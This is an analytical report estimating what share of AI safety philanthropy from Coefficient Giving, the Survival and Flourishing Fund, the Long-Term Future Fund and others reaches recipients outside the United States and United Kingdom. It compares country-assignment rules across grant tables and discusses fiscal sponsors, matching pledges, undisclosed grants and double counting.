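# How much AI safety philanthropy goes outside the United States and the United Kingdom

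## Who funds AI safety and what their records show

AI safety philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, tests of whether models have dangerous abilities, work on laws and technical standards, and courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. Recipients include nonprofit organisations, university laboratories, some companies and many individual researchers. A few funders supply most of the money, and many of the best-known recipients are in the United States and the United Kingdom. It is harder to establish how much goes elsewhere, because the main evidence is the funders' own lists of grants, which rarely give a country.

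The definition excludes government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety researchers, even where they support the same research that philanthropists fund. It also excludes giving for AI ethics work, such as work on privacy or bias in hiring software, unless the funder connects that work to severe harm.

The boundaries of AI safety philanthropy are often unclear in practice. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications from fields as different as alignment research, information security and the economics of AI. Some funds also mix company money with private gifts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that began in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from donors such as Schmidt Sciences and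 Jaan Tallinn. Only the donors' contributions count as philanthropy here.

### The main funders and how they choose

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). One private donor decides case by case which of Coefficient Giving's recommended AI safety grants to fund.

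Coefficient Giving chooses both causes and individual grants by importance, neglectedness (whether others already give them enough attention) and tractability (whether more money would help). Its staff usually find the recipients, though they also run open calls. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator talks to a possible recipient, writes up the case for senior staff, and then spends one to three months on a fuller inquiry that takes about 20 hours of the recipient's time. After senior staff approve the grant, Coefficient normally recommends it to a separate body, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, which does its own legal checks and pays the grant. Grant sizes vary widely. In 2025 the technical AI safety team gave $157 million in more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000. Coefficient's older grant lists include $19,200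 for a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI and $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-creator of Skype. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and evaluations, and donors then decide what to pay. Its method, the S-Process, works roughly as follows. For every application, each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, enters a function showing how much good they expect further dollars to do at each level of funding. Tallinn enters his own functions for how far to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

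Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, in three tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. This can matter a good deal for a small group far from the centre of the field. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague received a recommendation of $706,000 that year, $689,000 of it from the three recommenders in one track. A change of recommenders may also move a country's total sharply from one year to the next, regardless of what has happened in the country.

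SFF also has quicker ways to make grants. Trusted individuals can approve "speculation grants" before a round ends. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute this way. An Initiative Committee makes further grants without applications. The 88 recommendations in the 2025 announcement have a median of about $240,000 and a mean of about $390,000 (own calculation, including matching pledges).

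The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a much smaller scale. From 2017 until it closed in August 2026, it pooled gifts from donors and took open applications, many of them from individuals. Its managers mostly worked on it part-time. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) presents this as a deliberate choice to rely on people who spent most of their time running organisations, doing research or working on policy. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) counts more than 820 LTFF grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Grants this small are a poor guide to total spending. They might show where newcomers live better than the larger lists do, but the newcomers' locations are not on record.

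Several other funders are smaller, newer or less documented:

- Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises large donors and runs some funds of its own.
- Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million, with interests that include AI misuse and cooperation between advanced AI systems.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays mainly for academic research, of which AI safety is one part.
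- Manifund lets individual "regrantors" give away money on their own judgement, and posts its grants publicly.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, pools several donors' money for grants that cannot wait.

### What a public record contains

The three main lists differ in their fields. The table sets out one real entry from each.

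| | SFF | Coefficient Giving | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Round, source of money, organisation, amount, receiving charity, purpose | Title, organisation, focus area, amount, date, and often a short description | Fund, grantee, description, amount, round |
| Recipient | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | ETH Zürich | "(Anonymous)" |
| Amount | $730,000 from Tallinn, with $228,000 more as a matching pledge, and $622,000 from Moskovitz | $130,000 | $9,887 |
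| Purpose | General support | A benchmark of whether AI agents can devise attacks that beat published defences | "Scholarship for MSc at TUM or KCL for 2023/2024" |
| Date or round | 2026 | September 2024 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Country | No field | No field | No field |

SFF's record is the most useful of the three for tracing money because it lists the organisation that does the work separately from the charity that receives the payment. But readers have to find out for themselves where the work is done. The 2026 entry doesn't show that the research group is in Prague, and it names the receiving charity as "Epistea US". In 2025 the payee for the same group was "Epistea, z.s.", where "z.s." is the Czech abbreviation for a registered association. Someone who classified the grants by payee name would count a Czech grant in 2025 and an American one in 2026.

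The SFF table also has no field for cause, and SFF funds work outside AI. The 2026 entries include the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on ageing, and the 2025 entries include a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University that may or may not count as AI safety under the definition above. Any share calculated from the whole table therefore only approximates the share for SFF's AI safety giving.

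Coefficient Giving's grant list on the former Open Philanthropy website had a column for focus area, so the AI grants are easy to identify. Readers have to infer location from the recipient's name and the grant description. Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* names the professor in charge, Florian Tramèr, and the call for proposals that led to the grant. It doesn't mention Switzerland, though many readers will know the university is there. Location is harder to infer for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $212,510 to support a website on AI risk scenarios. The name is Spanish, but the organisation could be in Spain or any of some twenty other countries, and the description isn't enough to determine which.

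A recipient's familiar name can also mislead readers about where a grant goes. Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support* reproduces a Coefficient record from November 2023 of a $25,000 grant that let Tramèr, a professor in Zürich, and a doctoral student run a competition. The recipient is the American foundation that raises money for the Swiss university. A sorting program might well place the recipients of two grants for Tramèr's work, made less than a year apart, on different continents.

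LTFF's records are the least detailed. Habryka described the format of its older reports, which gave each recipient's name, the amount and a one-sentence description, sometimes with the managers' reasoning. The later database kept only the short entry. The scholarship in the table lists both TUM (the Technical University of Munich) and KCL (King's College London), so the student could have been going to either Germany or Britain. Of 48 LTFF entries from the second and third quarters of 2023, eleven don't name the grantee and only six mention a city or a university (own count from the fund's public database). Most of the rest resemble an $8,800 grant for one named person to spend two months testing their aptitude for alignment research. Identifying the country of such a grant requires finding out where a private individual lived at the time.

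The two larger funders must know more about where their grants go than they publish. Coefficient's account of its process gives the median time from formal approval to payment in 2024 as 22 days for American nonprofits and 40 for foreign ones, and 50 days for American universities and 76 for foreign ones. To calculate those figures, it must have sorted recipients into American and foreign. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules also depend on location. It can recommend grants to charities in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US", while companies outside the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia may face stricter conditions. Individuals in any country need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charity of its own. Either funder could probably publish its recipients' countries with little effort.

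Some grants are missing from the public records or appear there without a name, and this report counts both kinds as undisclosed. In mid-2026 Coefficient's public list for its AI fund held 184 grants dated 2025, although its chief executive had reported more than 200 from the technical safety team alone. Late posting may explain part of the gap. The Transformative AI Fund, LTFF's successor, will keep sensitive grants out of the public database and include them only in aggregate reports. It has promised to break those reports down by cause and grant size but has not mentioned a breakdown by country.

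### Databases that pool the records

Volunteers have tried several times to combine these lists. Vipul Naik and Issa Rice compiled the Donations List Website and released its data for reuse. A later site, OpenBook, took most of its rows from that data, added recent grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and EA Funds (the group of funds to which LTFF belonged), and launched with about 4,000 entries. Its makers removed some gifts by the Gates foundation and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin that were far larger than the rest. This was sensible for browsing, but it means the site's totals depend on what its makers chose to leave out. Early users also found the same organisation listed twice, as "Centre" and "Center" for Effective Altruism.

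*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) is the newest source, and Foerster describes it as "entirely piggybacking off of existing data". A script collects the funders' published figures, so the site is easy to keep current. Within days of the launch in February 2026, users pointed out that the smallest entries looked like script errors and that Coefficient's grants stopped in September. Foerster corrected both problems.

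Users of these tools still have to look up recipients one at a time. Foerster's launch post mentions no country data, and a script that copies published fields cannot add one that the funders left out. OpenBook drew on the same lists. The Longterm Wiki entry for the ETH foundation lists the funder, recipient, programme, date, source and notes, but no country. Anyone adding a country would have to choose between where the recipient is based and where the work takes place. Open Philanthropy gave about $3 million to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine for a trial of mosquito nets in Côte d'Ivoire, and that grant could reasonably be tagged as either the United Kingdom or Côte d'Ivoire.

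Pooling can also count the same money twice. The old Open Philanthropy list includes a payment of $4,929,000 to EA Funds for regranting (passing on as grants to others), and the fund that received it publishes its own grants too. If the two lists are combined, the same dollars can appear first as a payment to a large intermediary and again as small grants to people in Italy, Hungary or the Philippines.

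### The donor's country and the recipient's country

The share of funding that goes outside the United States and the United Kingdom depends on where recipients are located. The donor's nationality is easier to find, but it is not a substitute. Tallinn is Estonian, but SFF keeps its donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend gifts, at a charity in California, and the recipients may be anywhere that its rules allow. In 2025, $400,000 from Tallinn went to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, which counts toward the share because the recipient is in Switzerland. Macroscopic Ventures is based in Switzerland, but a grant from it to a laboratory in California would add nothing to the total for continental Europe.

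SFF's main round for 2026 shows how little money can go to a donor's home country. The round came to $63.64 million, with Moskovitz as a second donor beside Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian. The only recipient with a recognisably Estonian name was Tallinn University of Technology, which was to get $30,000 for a mathematics conference, $26,000 of it from Moskovitz.

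## How a grant is assigned to a country

A single grant could be assigned to any of several countries. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a British research group that works on China and AI. The payee was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a Californian charity that handles money for other groups. Someone sorting grants by country could call this one American because of the payee, British because of where the researchers work, or Chinese because of their subject.

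### Three rules and a formula

The legal-recipient rule assigns a grant to the country of the registered body that receives the payment. SFF names that body for almost every grant, so two people applying the rule to its list should get nearly the same answer. The rule's weakness is that the recipient may do only administrative work.

The operating-base rule assigns a grant to the country where most of the funded people work. This is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much money goes abroad, because it reflects where the salaries and skills are. But it requires information from outside the grant lists, and the assigned country can become outdated when a team moves.

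The target rule assigns a grant to the country whose people or policy the work is meant to affect. LTFF gave the London company Conjecture $72,827 for a two-day workshop that brought alignment researchers from the United States and Britain together with AI researchers and entrepreneurs from Japan. The target rule counts this grant as Japanese, while the other two rules count it as British. The target rule is hard to apply to a whole list of grants because most technical research, such as a study of how language models represent concepts, has no national target. Much of the money would end up in a category called "the world", and the rest would depend on how the sorter read each project's aims. The rule can still noticeably change the results, since the Oxford lab alone would add 2.1 percentage points to SFF's 2025 share. The calculations below use only the other two rules.

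Once each grant has a country, the share outside the US and UK is:

share = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Here a is the amount of each grant, and w is the share of it assigned outside the two countries. For most grants w is either 0 or 1, but it can be a fraction if a grant has two payees or a team works in several places. The denominator includes every grant in the list, even those with no known country. Those grants have the same effect as grants to the United States or the United Kingdom, which tends to make the result too low.

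### The 2024 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) main rounds for 2024 and 2025 can serve as test cases. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives a total of $19.01 million, which matches the sum of its individual rows.

The payee's name often shows which country it is based in. "Stichting" indicates a Dutch foundation, "e.V." a German association, "AS" a Norwegian company, and "gUG" a small German nonprofit company. "Ltd." is less helpful, since companies in Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel all use it.

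A recipient's operating base is harder to determine than its legal location, and the bases in the tables are this report's own classification. Where the base is unclear, the grant is assigned to the country of its legal recipient. "Probably" marks a best guess. The table includes every recipient whose legal location or operating base is outside the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Organisation, 2024 | Amount | Legal recipient | Operating base |
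|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | Czechia (Epistea) | United States |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $364,000 | Switzerland | Switzerland |
| Langsikt | $199,000 | Norway | Norway |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $184,000 | United States (Players Philanthropy Fund) | Netherlands, probably |
| Good Ancestors Policy | $171,000 | Australia | Australia |
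| Sentinel | $131,000 | Czechia (Epistea) | Unclear, left in Czechia |
| Talos Network | $123,000 | Germany | Belgium or Germany |
| SaferAI | $95,000 | France | France |
| Simplex | $74,000 | Czechia (Epistea) | United States |
| Impact Academy | $72,000 | Sweden or Norway | Unclear, left in Scandinavia |
| Pour Demain | $70,000 | Switzerland | Switzerland |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | $64,000 | Czechia (Epistea) | Czechia |
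| CeSIA | $48,000 | France (EffiSciences) | France |
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab | $32,000 | Australia (Australian National University) | Australia |
| Legal Safety Lab | $29,000 | United States (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) | Netherlands |
| Total outside the US and UK | | $1,948,000 (10.2%) | $1,582,000 (8.3%) |

The legal-recipient rule gives the higher figure for 2024, mostly because of one grant. Epistea, the Czech charity, received $774,000 for four groups that year. Only $64,000 was for the research group in Prague, while $579,000 was for two American groups: Simplex, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

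The share outside the United States and Britain is 8.3% when grants are assigned by operating base. That includes three grants whose location is uncertain, to Sentinel, Impact Academy, and the AI Standards Lab with Holtman Systems Research. If all three were assigned to the United States or Britain, the share would be 6.3%.

### The 2025 round

The 2025 round was larger, at $34.33 million, and again the rows add up to the announced total.

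| Organisation, 2025 | Amount | Legal recipient | Operating base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | $706,000 | Czechia (Epistea) | Czechia |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $400,000 | Switzerland | Switzerland |
| ILINA Program | $369,000 | United States (BERI) | Kenya |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $336,000 | Not established (Impact Academy Limited) | Singapore |
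| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $328,000 | United States (Players Philanthropy Fund) | Netherlands, probably |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | France | France |
| OAISIS | $251,000 | Germany (Whistleblower Netzwerk) | Unclear, left in Germany |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | United States (Ashgro) | Israel, probably |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | Czechia (Epistea) | Unclear, left in Czechia |
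| Legal Safety Lab | $101,000 | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety | $101,000 | Canada (University of Toronto) | Canada |
| FABRIC | $85,000 | Czechia | Czechia |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience | $82,000 | Israel | Israel |
| Amplifying AI Safety | $30,000 | Czechia (Epistea) | Unclear, left in Czechia |
| Total outside the US and UK | | $2,195,000 (6.4%) | $3,368,000 (9.8%) |

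This time the operating-base rule gives the higher figure, by $1.17 million. Four groups account for the whole difference: ILINA, the Singapore hub, the AI Standards Lab with Holtman Systems Research, and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The country of Impact Academy Limited is unresolved. If it is outside the United States and Britain, the share by legal recipient rises to 7.4%, still below the share by operating base.

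### Why the error changes direction

When the two rules assign a grant to different countries, the cause is usually a fiscal sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's application rules require a nonprofit applicant to have charity status or a sponsor that has it. A new group can often find a sponsor much faster than it can set up a charity.

The project then legally becomes part of the sponsor. Ashgro, an American sponsor, says that the person leading a sponsored project becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro takes a percentage of the project's funding, typically starting at 5%. A 5% fee on the $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory would be $7,000, which would stay in the United States even though the whole grant counts as going abroad under the operating-base rule.

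American rules give donors a reason to prefer such arrangements. A private foundation that gives directly to a body without charity status must make an inquiry beforehand, sign a written agreement, collect reports and enter extra details in its tax return. A grant to a public charity acting as sponsor avoids this procedure, according to the Council on Foundations' *FAQ*. Foreign charities usually have to show that they would count as public charities under American rules before they can receive unrestricted money from an American foundation or donor-advised fund. Those rules include a test of where a charity's income comes from. A charity in good standing at home may fail that test, or may not want to pay for the legal work.

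The legal-recipient rule can understate or overstate the foreign share when a sponsor receives a grant for a project in another country. In 2025 it understated the share, because American sponsors received grants for foreign projects. The 2024 list shows that a foreign sponsor can make the share too high, and by a wide margin if it hosts one large American project.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project was to receive its recommended $2,035,000 directly. If Epistea had still been the payee, the share by legal recipient would have been 12.3%, about double the actual 6.4%, even though every amount and everyone's location would have been the same. The fall from 10.2% to 6.4% between the two years is therefore poor evidence that SFF lost interest in groups abroad.

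Groups also change payees as they grow. Legal Safety Lab was to get its 2024 money through an American charity and its 2025 money through its own Dutch foundation. The Singapore hub registered a company on 29 December 2025, according to companieshouse.sg's *SINGAPORE AI SAFETY HUB LTD*, and that company is its payee in SFF's 2026 round. Under the legal-recipient rule, these changes would look like new funding for the Netherlands and Singapore, although SFF already supported both groups. Simplex, by contrast, still had the Czech organization Epistea as its payee in 2026.

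Sponsorship between the United States and Britain is also common, but it does not affect the share, because these grants count as inside the two countries under either rule. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London was recommended $1,083,000 in 2024, with the American charity Founders Pledge, Inc. as payee. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that LTFF paid $121,575 to the British video maker Robert Miles through Ashgro. Such grants would matter a great deal for separate British and American totals, since the legal-recipient rule would greatly understate Britain's.

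### Groups that work in several countries

The operating-base rule assumes that most of the funded people work in one country, which is doubtful for several recipients in the 2025 list. The Future Society ($336,000) is an American charity that also works on European policy in Brussels. Timaeus ($276,000), which studies how neural networks change during training, has had researchers in Australia, the United States and Britain. AI Safety Camp ($200,000) runs research teams online, and its organisers and participants live in many countries.

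All three have American payees, so the table above excludes them. Together they account for $812,000, or 2.4% of the round. If their staff lists gave each person's country, w could be the fraction of paid staff abroad. Without that information, one half is an arbitrary but convenient middle value for w.

| Treatment of the 2025 round | Money outside the US and UK | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recipient | $2.20 million | 6.4% |
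| Operating base, clear cases only | $2.49 million | 7.3% |
| Operating base, as in the table of recipients | $3.37 million | 9.8% |
| The same, with half of the three groups | $3.77 million | 11.0% |
| The same, with all of the three groups | $4.18 million | 12.2% |

The clear cases exclude five grants, worth $877,000, to groups whose base is uncertain or only probable. This makes the range, from 7.3% to 12.2%, wider than the gap between the two rules. Most of the range comes from groups that a reader could ask where they are based.

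Even 12.2% isn't a firm upper limit. For example, Medronho was recommended for $564,000, with Ashgro as payee. Its name is Portuguese for the fruit of the strawberry tree, so the group may be in Portugal, though the name may have nothing to do with its location. Counting it as foreign would add 1.6 percentage points.

### Recommendations and payments

The totals so far are SFF's recommendations, some of which differ from what it expected to pay, mainly because of the speculation grants described earlier. An applicant that had already received a speculation grant larger than its final recommendation kept the larger amount. SFF therefore expected to distribute $19.86 million for the 2024 round, $0.85 million more than it recommended.

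More than half of that excess belongs to a single Australian grant. The laboratory at the Australian National University had a recommendation of $32,000 but had already been awarded $480,000. The running list kept by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in its version of November 2026, gives only the larger number. Using expected payments instead of recommendations changes the results as follows (own calculation):

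| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recipient, recommendations | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| Legal recipient, expected payments | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Operating base, recommendations | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| Operating base, expected payments | 10.2% | 9.6% |

When grants are assigned by operating base, the share rises between the two years if measured by recommendations but falls slightly if measured by expected payments. The main rounds therefore give no good evidence of a trend in the share in either direction. The dollar amount grew on both measures because the 2025 round was much larger.

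Other changes after an announcement are smaller. The Toronto grant is now split equally between the University of Toronto and the University of Michigan, which moves about $50,000 back to the United States and lowers the 2025 share by 0.15 points. SFF warns in its announcements that fiscal sponsors and purposes may change, and that some grants may never happen because they are too difficult to arrange. Two calculations can therefore differ because they use lists from different dates.

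#### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began to make some of its recommendations as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. These pledges came to $9.71 million, or 28% of the round. The recipient chooses the rate and the deadline. The Prague research group had a $306,000 pledge at a rate of 1.5 to 1, so it had to raise $204,000 by the end of 2025 to claim the full amount. Recipients can also exclude certain donors from the match. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of a group that already gets regular funding from one large donor and wants to find others.

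In November 2026, almost a year after the Prague group's deadline, SFF still listed the $306,000 as a pledge and did not say whether the group had claimed it. SFF listed other pledges from the round the same way.

Groups based outside the two countries held $771,000 of the itemised pledges. This was 23% of the money recommended to them, a little below the proportion for the whole round. If Tallinn paid no pledges, their share by operating base would rise from 9.8% to 10.5%, because American and British groups would lose a larger proportion of their money. The share would be 7.7% if only the foreign groups failed to raise matching funds, and 13.3% if only they succeeded. Foreign groups may find it harder to raise these funds, especially if local donors have never heard of AI safety, but the public list doesn't show whether they do.

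### Grants outside the main round

A funder's annual total also depends on which of its grant lists one counts. In 2024, SFF also made grants through a $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce limits on how AI chips are used, and through the Initiative Committee, which granted $16.6 million (own sum).

The committee's largest grant was $4 million to Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. This was more than twice what all foreign recipients together were to get in the main round. The three lists total $40.6 million for 2024, of which $6.5 million, or 15.9%, went to groups based outside the United States and Britain. Mila's grant accounts for almost ten of those percentage points. The foreign sum also includes $400,000 for Rootclaim, an Israeli company that assesses evidence on disputed questions, whose work may not count as AI safety.

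The 2024 figure is about 8% if it covers one round and about 16% if it covers the funder's whole year. The whole-year figure is better for measuring how much money reached other countries. The single-round figure is more useful for judging how groups abroad do when they apply, because it excludes the committee's grants, which nobody could apply for.

### Undisclosed grants

No rule can assign undisclosed grants to a country. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 LTFF grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. In the following eleven months, Zhang and colleagues withheld reports on another 13 grantees, who received $529,819. They also published grants to 25 people or groups without naming them, worth a further $790,251.

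These sums come to $2.73 million in just over two years, or 7.8% of the nearly $35 million that LTFF gave in total. If U is the undisclosed money, A the known money abroad and T the known total, the true share abroad must lie between A ÷ (T + U) and (A + U) ÷ (T + U). The gap between these limits is the undisclosed fraction of all the money. For LTFF's lifetime total, the limits are therefore at least 7.8 percentage points apart, even if every named grant can be assigned to a country.

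The missing grants may not be a random sample. LTFF's managers have said that only a small minority of privacy requests involve dangerous information, and that most people who make them don't want to be publicly associated with the field. A researcher in a country with tense relations with the United States might have more reason than others to stay off an American or British funder's list. If so, a larger share of the undisclosed money would go abroad. But most of these grants are small. The 52 in the earlier period averaged about $27,000, so even if they all went abroad, they would make little difference to a total that comes mostly from Coefficient Giving.

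SFF's main rounds have almost none of this problem, as the named rows match the announced totals.

### Money that appears twice

Regranting can cause large sums to be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced a total of $21.29 million for its second round of 2023, which includes $9.62 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme funded mainly by Tallinn. Tallinn asked for the Lightspeed grants to be included, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Adding Lightspeed's own list to SFF's would therefore double-count $9.62 million, or 45% of SFF's total for the round.

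Some of these grants also overlapped with speculation grants that had already been paid. In its notes to the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counts this money under Lightspeed when totaling recommendations, but under SFF or its sister company when totaling payments, so the subtotals for recommendations and payments are not consistent with each other.

LTFF is a similar case. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022, so nearly half of that year's LTFF money could appear in two lists. This double counting usually lowers the share abroad, because the first entry is a payment to an American or British intermediary and adds only to the denominator. The second entry may add a little to the numerator.

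If an intermediary publishes all of its grants, the best solution is to count those grants and leave out the payment to the intermediary. Otherwise, the payment has to be counted under the intermediary's country. In SFF's 2024 round, for example, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund received a recommendation of $530,000 through an American charity. If a quarter of that money later went to people abroad, the true share would be 0.7 percentage points higher than the table shows.

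Open Philanthropy gave a larger pool of this kind, $12 million, to the American research organisation FAR.AI for grants to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, experts must nominate the researchers because FAR.AI has limited capacity to evaluate them. Open Philanthropy's entry for the grant can give FAR.AI's location but not the researchers' locations.

### Grants that cover several years

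Funders normally record a grant in the year they make it, even if the recipient spends it over several years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Recording the whole grant in 2021 adds about $11 million to the US total for that year, while spreading it evenly adds about $2.2 million a year from 2021 to 2025.

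Spreading a multi-year grant over its term can change the share that goes abroad considerably. If a funder gives $60 million in a year and $5 million of it goes abroad, the share is 8.3%. If $11 million of the American money is a five-year grant, and only a fifth of it is counted in that year, the share rises to 9.8%. In each of the four later years, the adjustment adds $2.2 million of American spending, which lowers the share.

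Foreign grants can also cover more than one year. LTFF gave $100,000 to the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, to cover half of a two-year stipend. But few public entries give a duration, so we can't correct for this consistently. Adding several years together reduces the problem, but large grants made near the end of the period will still pay for work after it.

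### Grants for other causes

Some grants on SFF's 2025 list clearly fall outside AI safety. SecureDNA ($1.5 million) screens orders for synthetic DNA. Ovelle Bio ($667,000) works on fertility, the Vitalism Charity Project ($220,000) on extending life, Panoplia Laboratories ($60,000) on antiviral drugs, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters ($30,000) on food supplies after a catastrophe.

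All five have American payees, so removing them lowers the total without changing the foreign sum. The share by operating base rises from 9.8% to 10.6%. SecureBio ($754,000) is harder to classify because it works mainly on preventing pandemics but also tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Leaving it out as well would raise the share to 10.8%.

Excluding doubtful grants to groups outside the United States and the United Kingdom would lower the share instead. FABRIC, a Czech group that received $85,000, runs educational camps for teenagers, some of whom later work on AI safety. Whether it belongs in the total depends on how directly a grant has to address the risk. Removing FABRIC along with the five non-AI groups would bring the share back down to 10.3%.

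## 2020 and 2021: small totals and few recipients abroad

In 2020 and 2021, so little money went abroad that a few grants determined the share of each funder's money that did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $1.82 million and $3.63 million in its two rounds of 2020, then $9.76 million and $9.61 million in its two rounds of 2021. LTFF spent $1.4 million in 2020 and reported about $4.7 million in grants for 2021. Open Philanthropy gave far more than either, including a single $38.9 million grant to an American think tank.

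The three funders gave about $2.95 million over the two years to the recipients identified outside the United States and the United Kingdom (own calculation, by operating base). Organisations and programmes received $2.72 million of this, and three individuals received the rest.

| Organisation or programme | Funder and year | Amount | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tübingen (two grants) | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $890,000 | Germany |
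| University of Toronto | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | $520,000 | Canada |
| PIBBSS fellowship, through EA Switzerland | LTFF, 2021 | $305,000 | Switzerland, doubtful |
| Hypermind (two contracts) | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $268,304 | France |
| Mila | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $237,931 | Canada |
| Université de Montréal | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $210,552 | Canada |
| AI Safety Support | SFF, 2021 | $200,000 | Australia, probably |
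| Swiss summer research programme (two grants) | LTFF, 2021 | $45,158 | Switzerland |
| AISS Inc | LTFF, 2021 | $25,000 | Australia, probably |
| Effective Thesis | SFF, 2020 | $15,000 | Czechia, probably |
| EA Sweden | LTFF, 2021 | $4,562 | Sweden |

For comparison, the same three funders were to give about $1.33 million in 2021 to David Krueger's new laboratory at the University of Cambridge.

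### SFF: about 1% in 2021

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists only one recipient that was probably based outside the United States and the United Kingdom. This was Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics in many fields. Its $15,000 was 0.4% of the money itemised for that round. The Future Society ($37,000) and Modeling Cooperation ($74,000), which builds mathematical models of competition between AI developers, worked across borders. Counting both as foreign would raise the share to 3.5%. These figures cover only the second round, which supplied two thirds of the fund's money in 2020.

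The clearest case of a recipient abroad in 2021 is AI Safety Support, which advised people trying to enter the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $200,000 for it, or 1.0% of the year's $19.37 million. Including three recipients with no clear base (AI Safety Camp, Modeling Cooperation again, and a small project on AI and international relations) would raise the share to 2.3%.

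The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists two more recipients whose names suggest they are outside the US and UK, but neither was an AI safety group. The European Biostasis Foundation ($103,000) is a Swiss organisation concerned with preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them. Emergent Ventures India ($115,000) is a general grant programme run by the Mercatus Center, an American research centre.

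The same round included $1,218,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a very large scale. The centre had moved from Berlin to London by then, so its grant counts as British. If it had stayed in Berlin, SFF's share for 2021 would have been 7.3% instead of 1.0%.

SFF's lists for these years may also be incomplete. In the second round of 2020 and the first of 2021, any one recommender could veto the public endorsement of a grant. The donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency programmer Jed McCaleb, could still fund a vetoed grant, but it would not appear among the round's recommendations.

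### LTFF: a higher share of much less money

Three reports cover the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) 2021 grants. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants, worth $1.65 million, made since the previous November. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, adds 18 grantees and $0.98 million. Another report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues covers the last months of the year, with 34 grantees and $2.08 million.

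The foreign grants identified in these reports come to $609,000, or 12.9% of the total. Half of that is a $305,000 grant for PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. The grant counts as foreign because its named recipient was EA Switzerland, the Swiss branch of the effective altruism movement, but the fellows could come from other countries. If the grant is not counted as foreign, the share falls to 6.4%.

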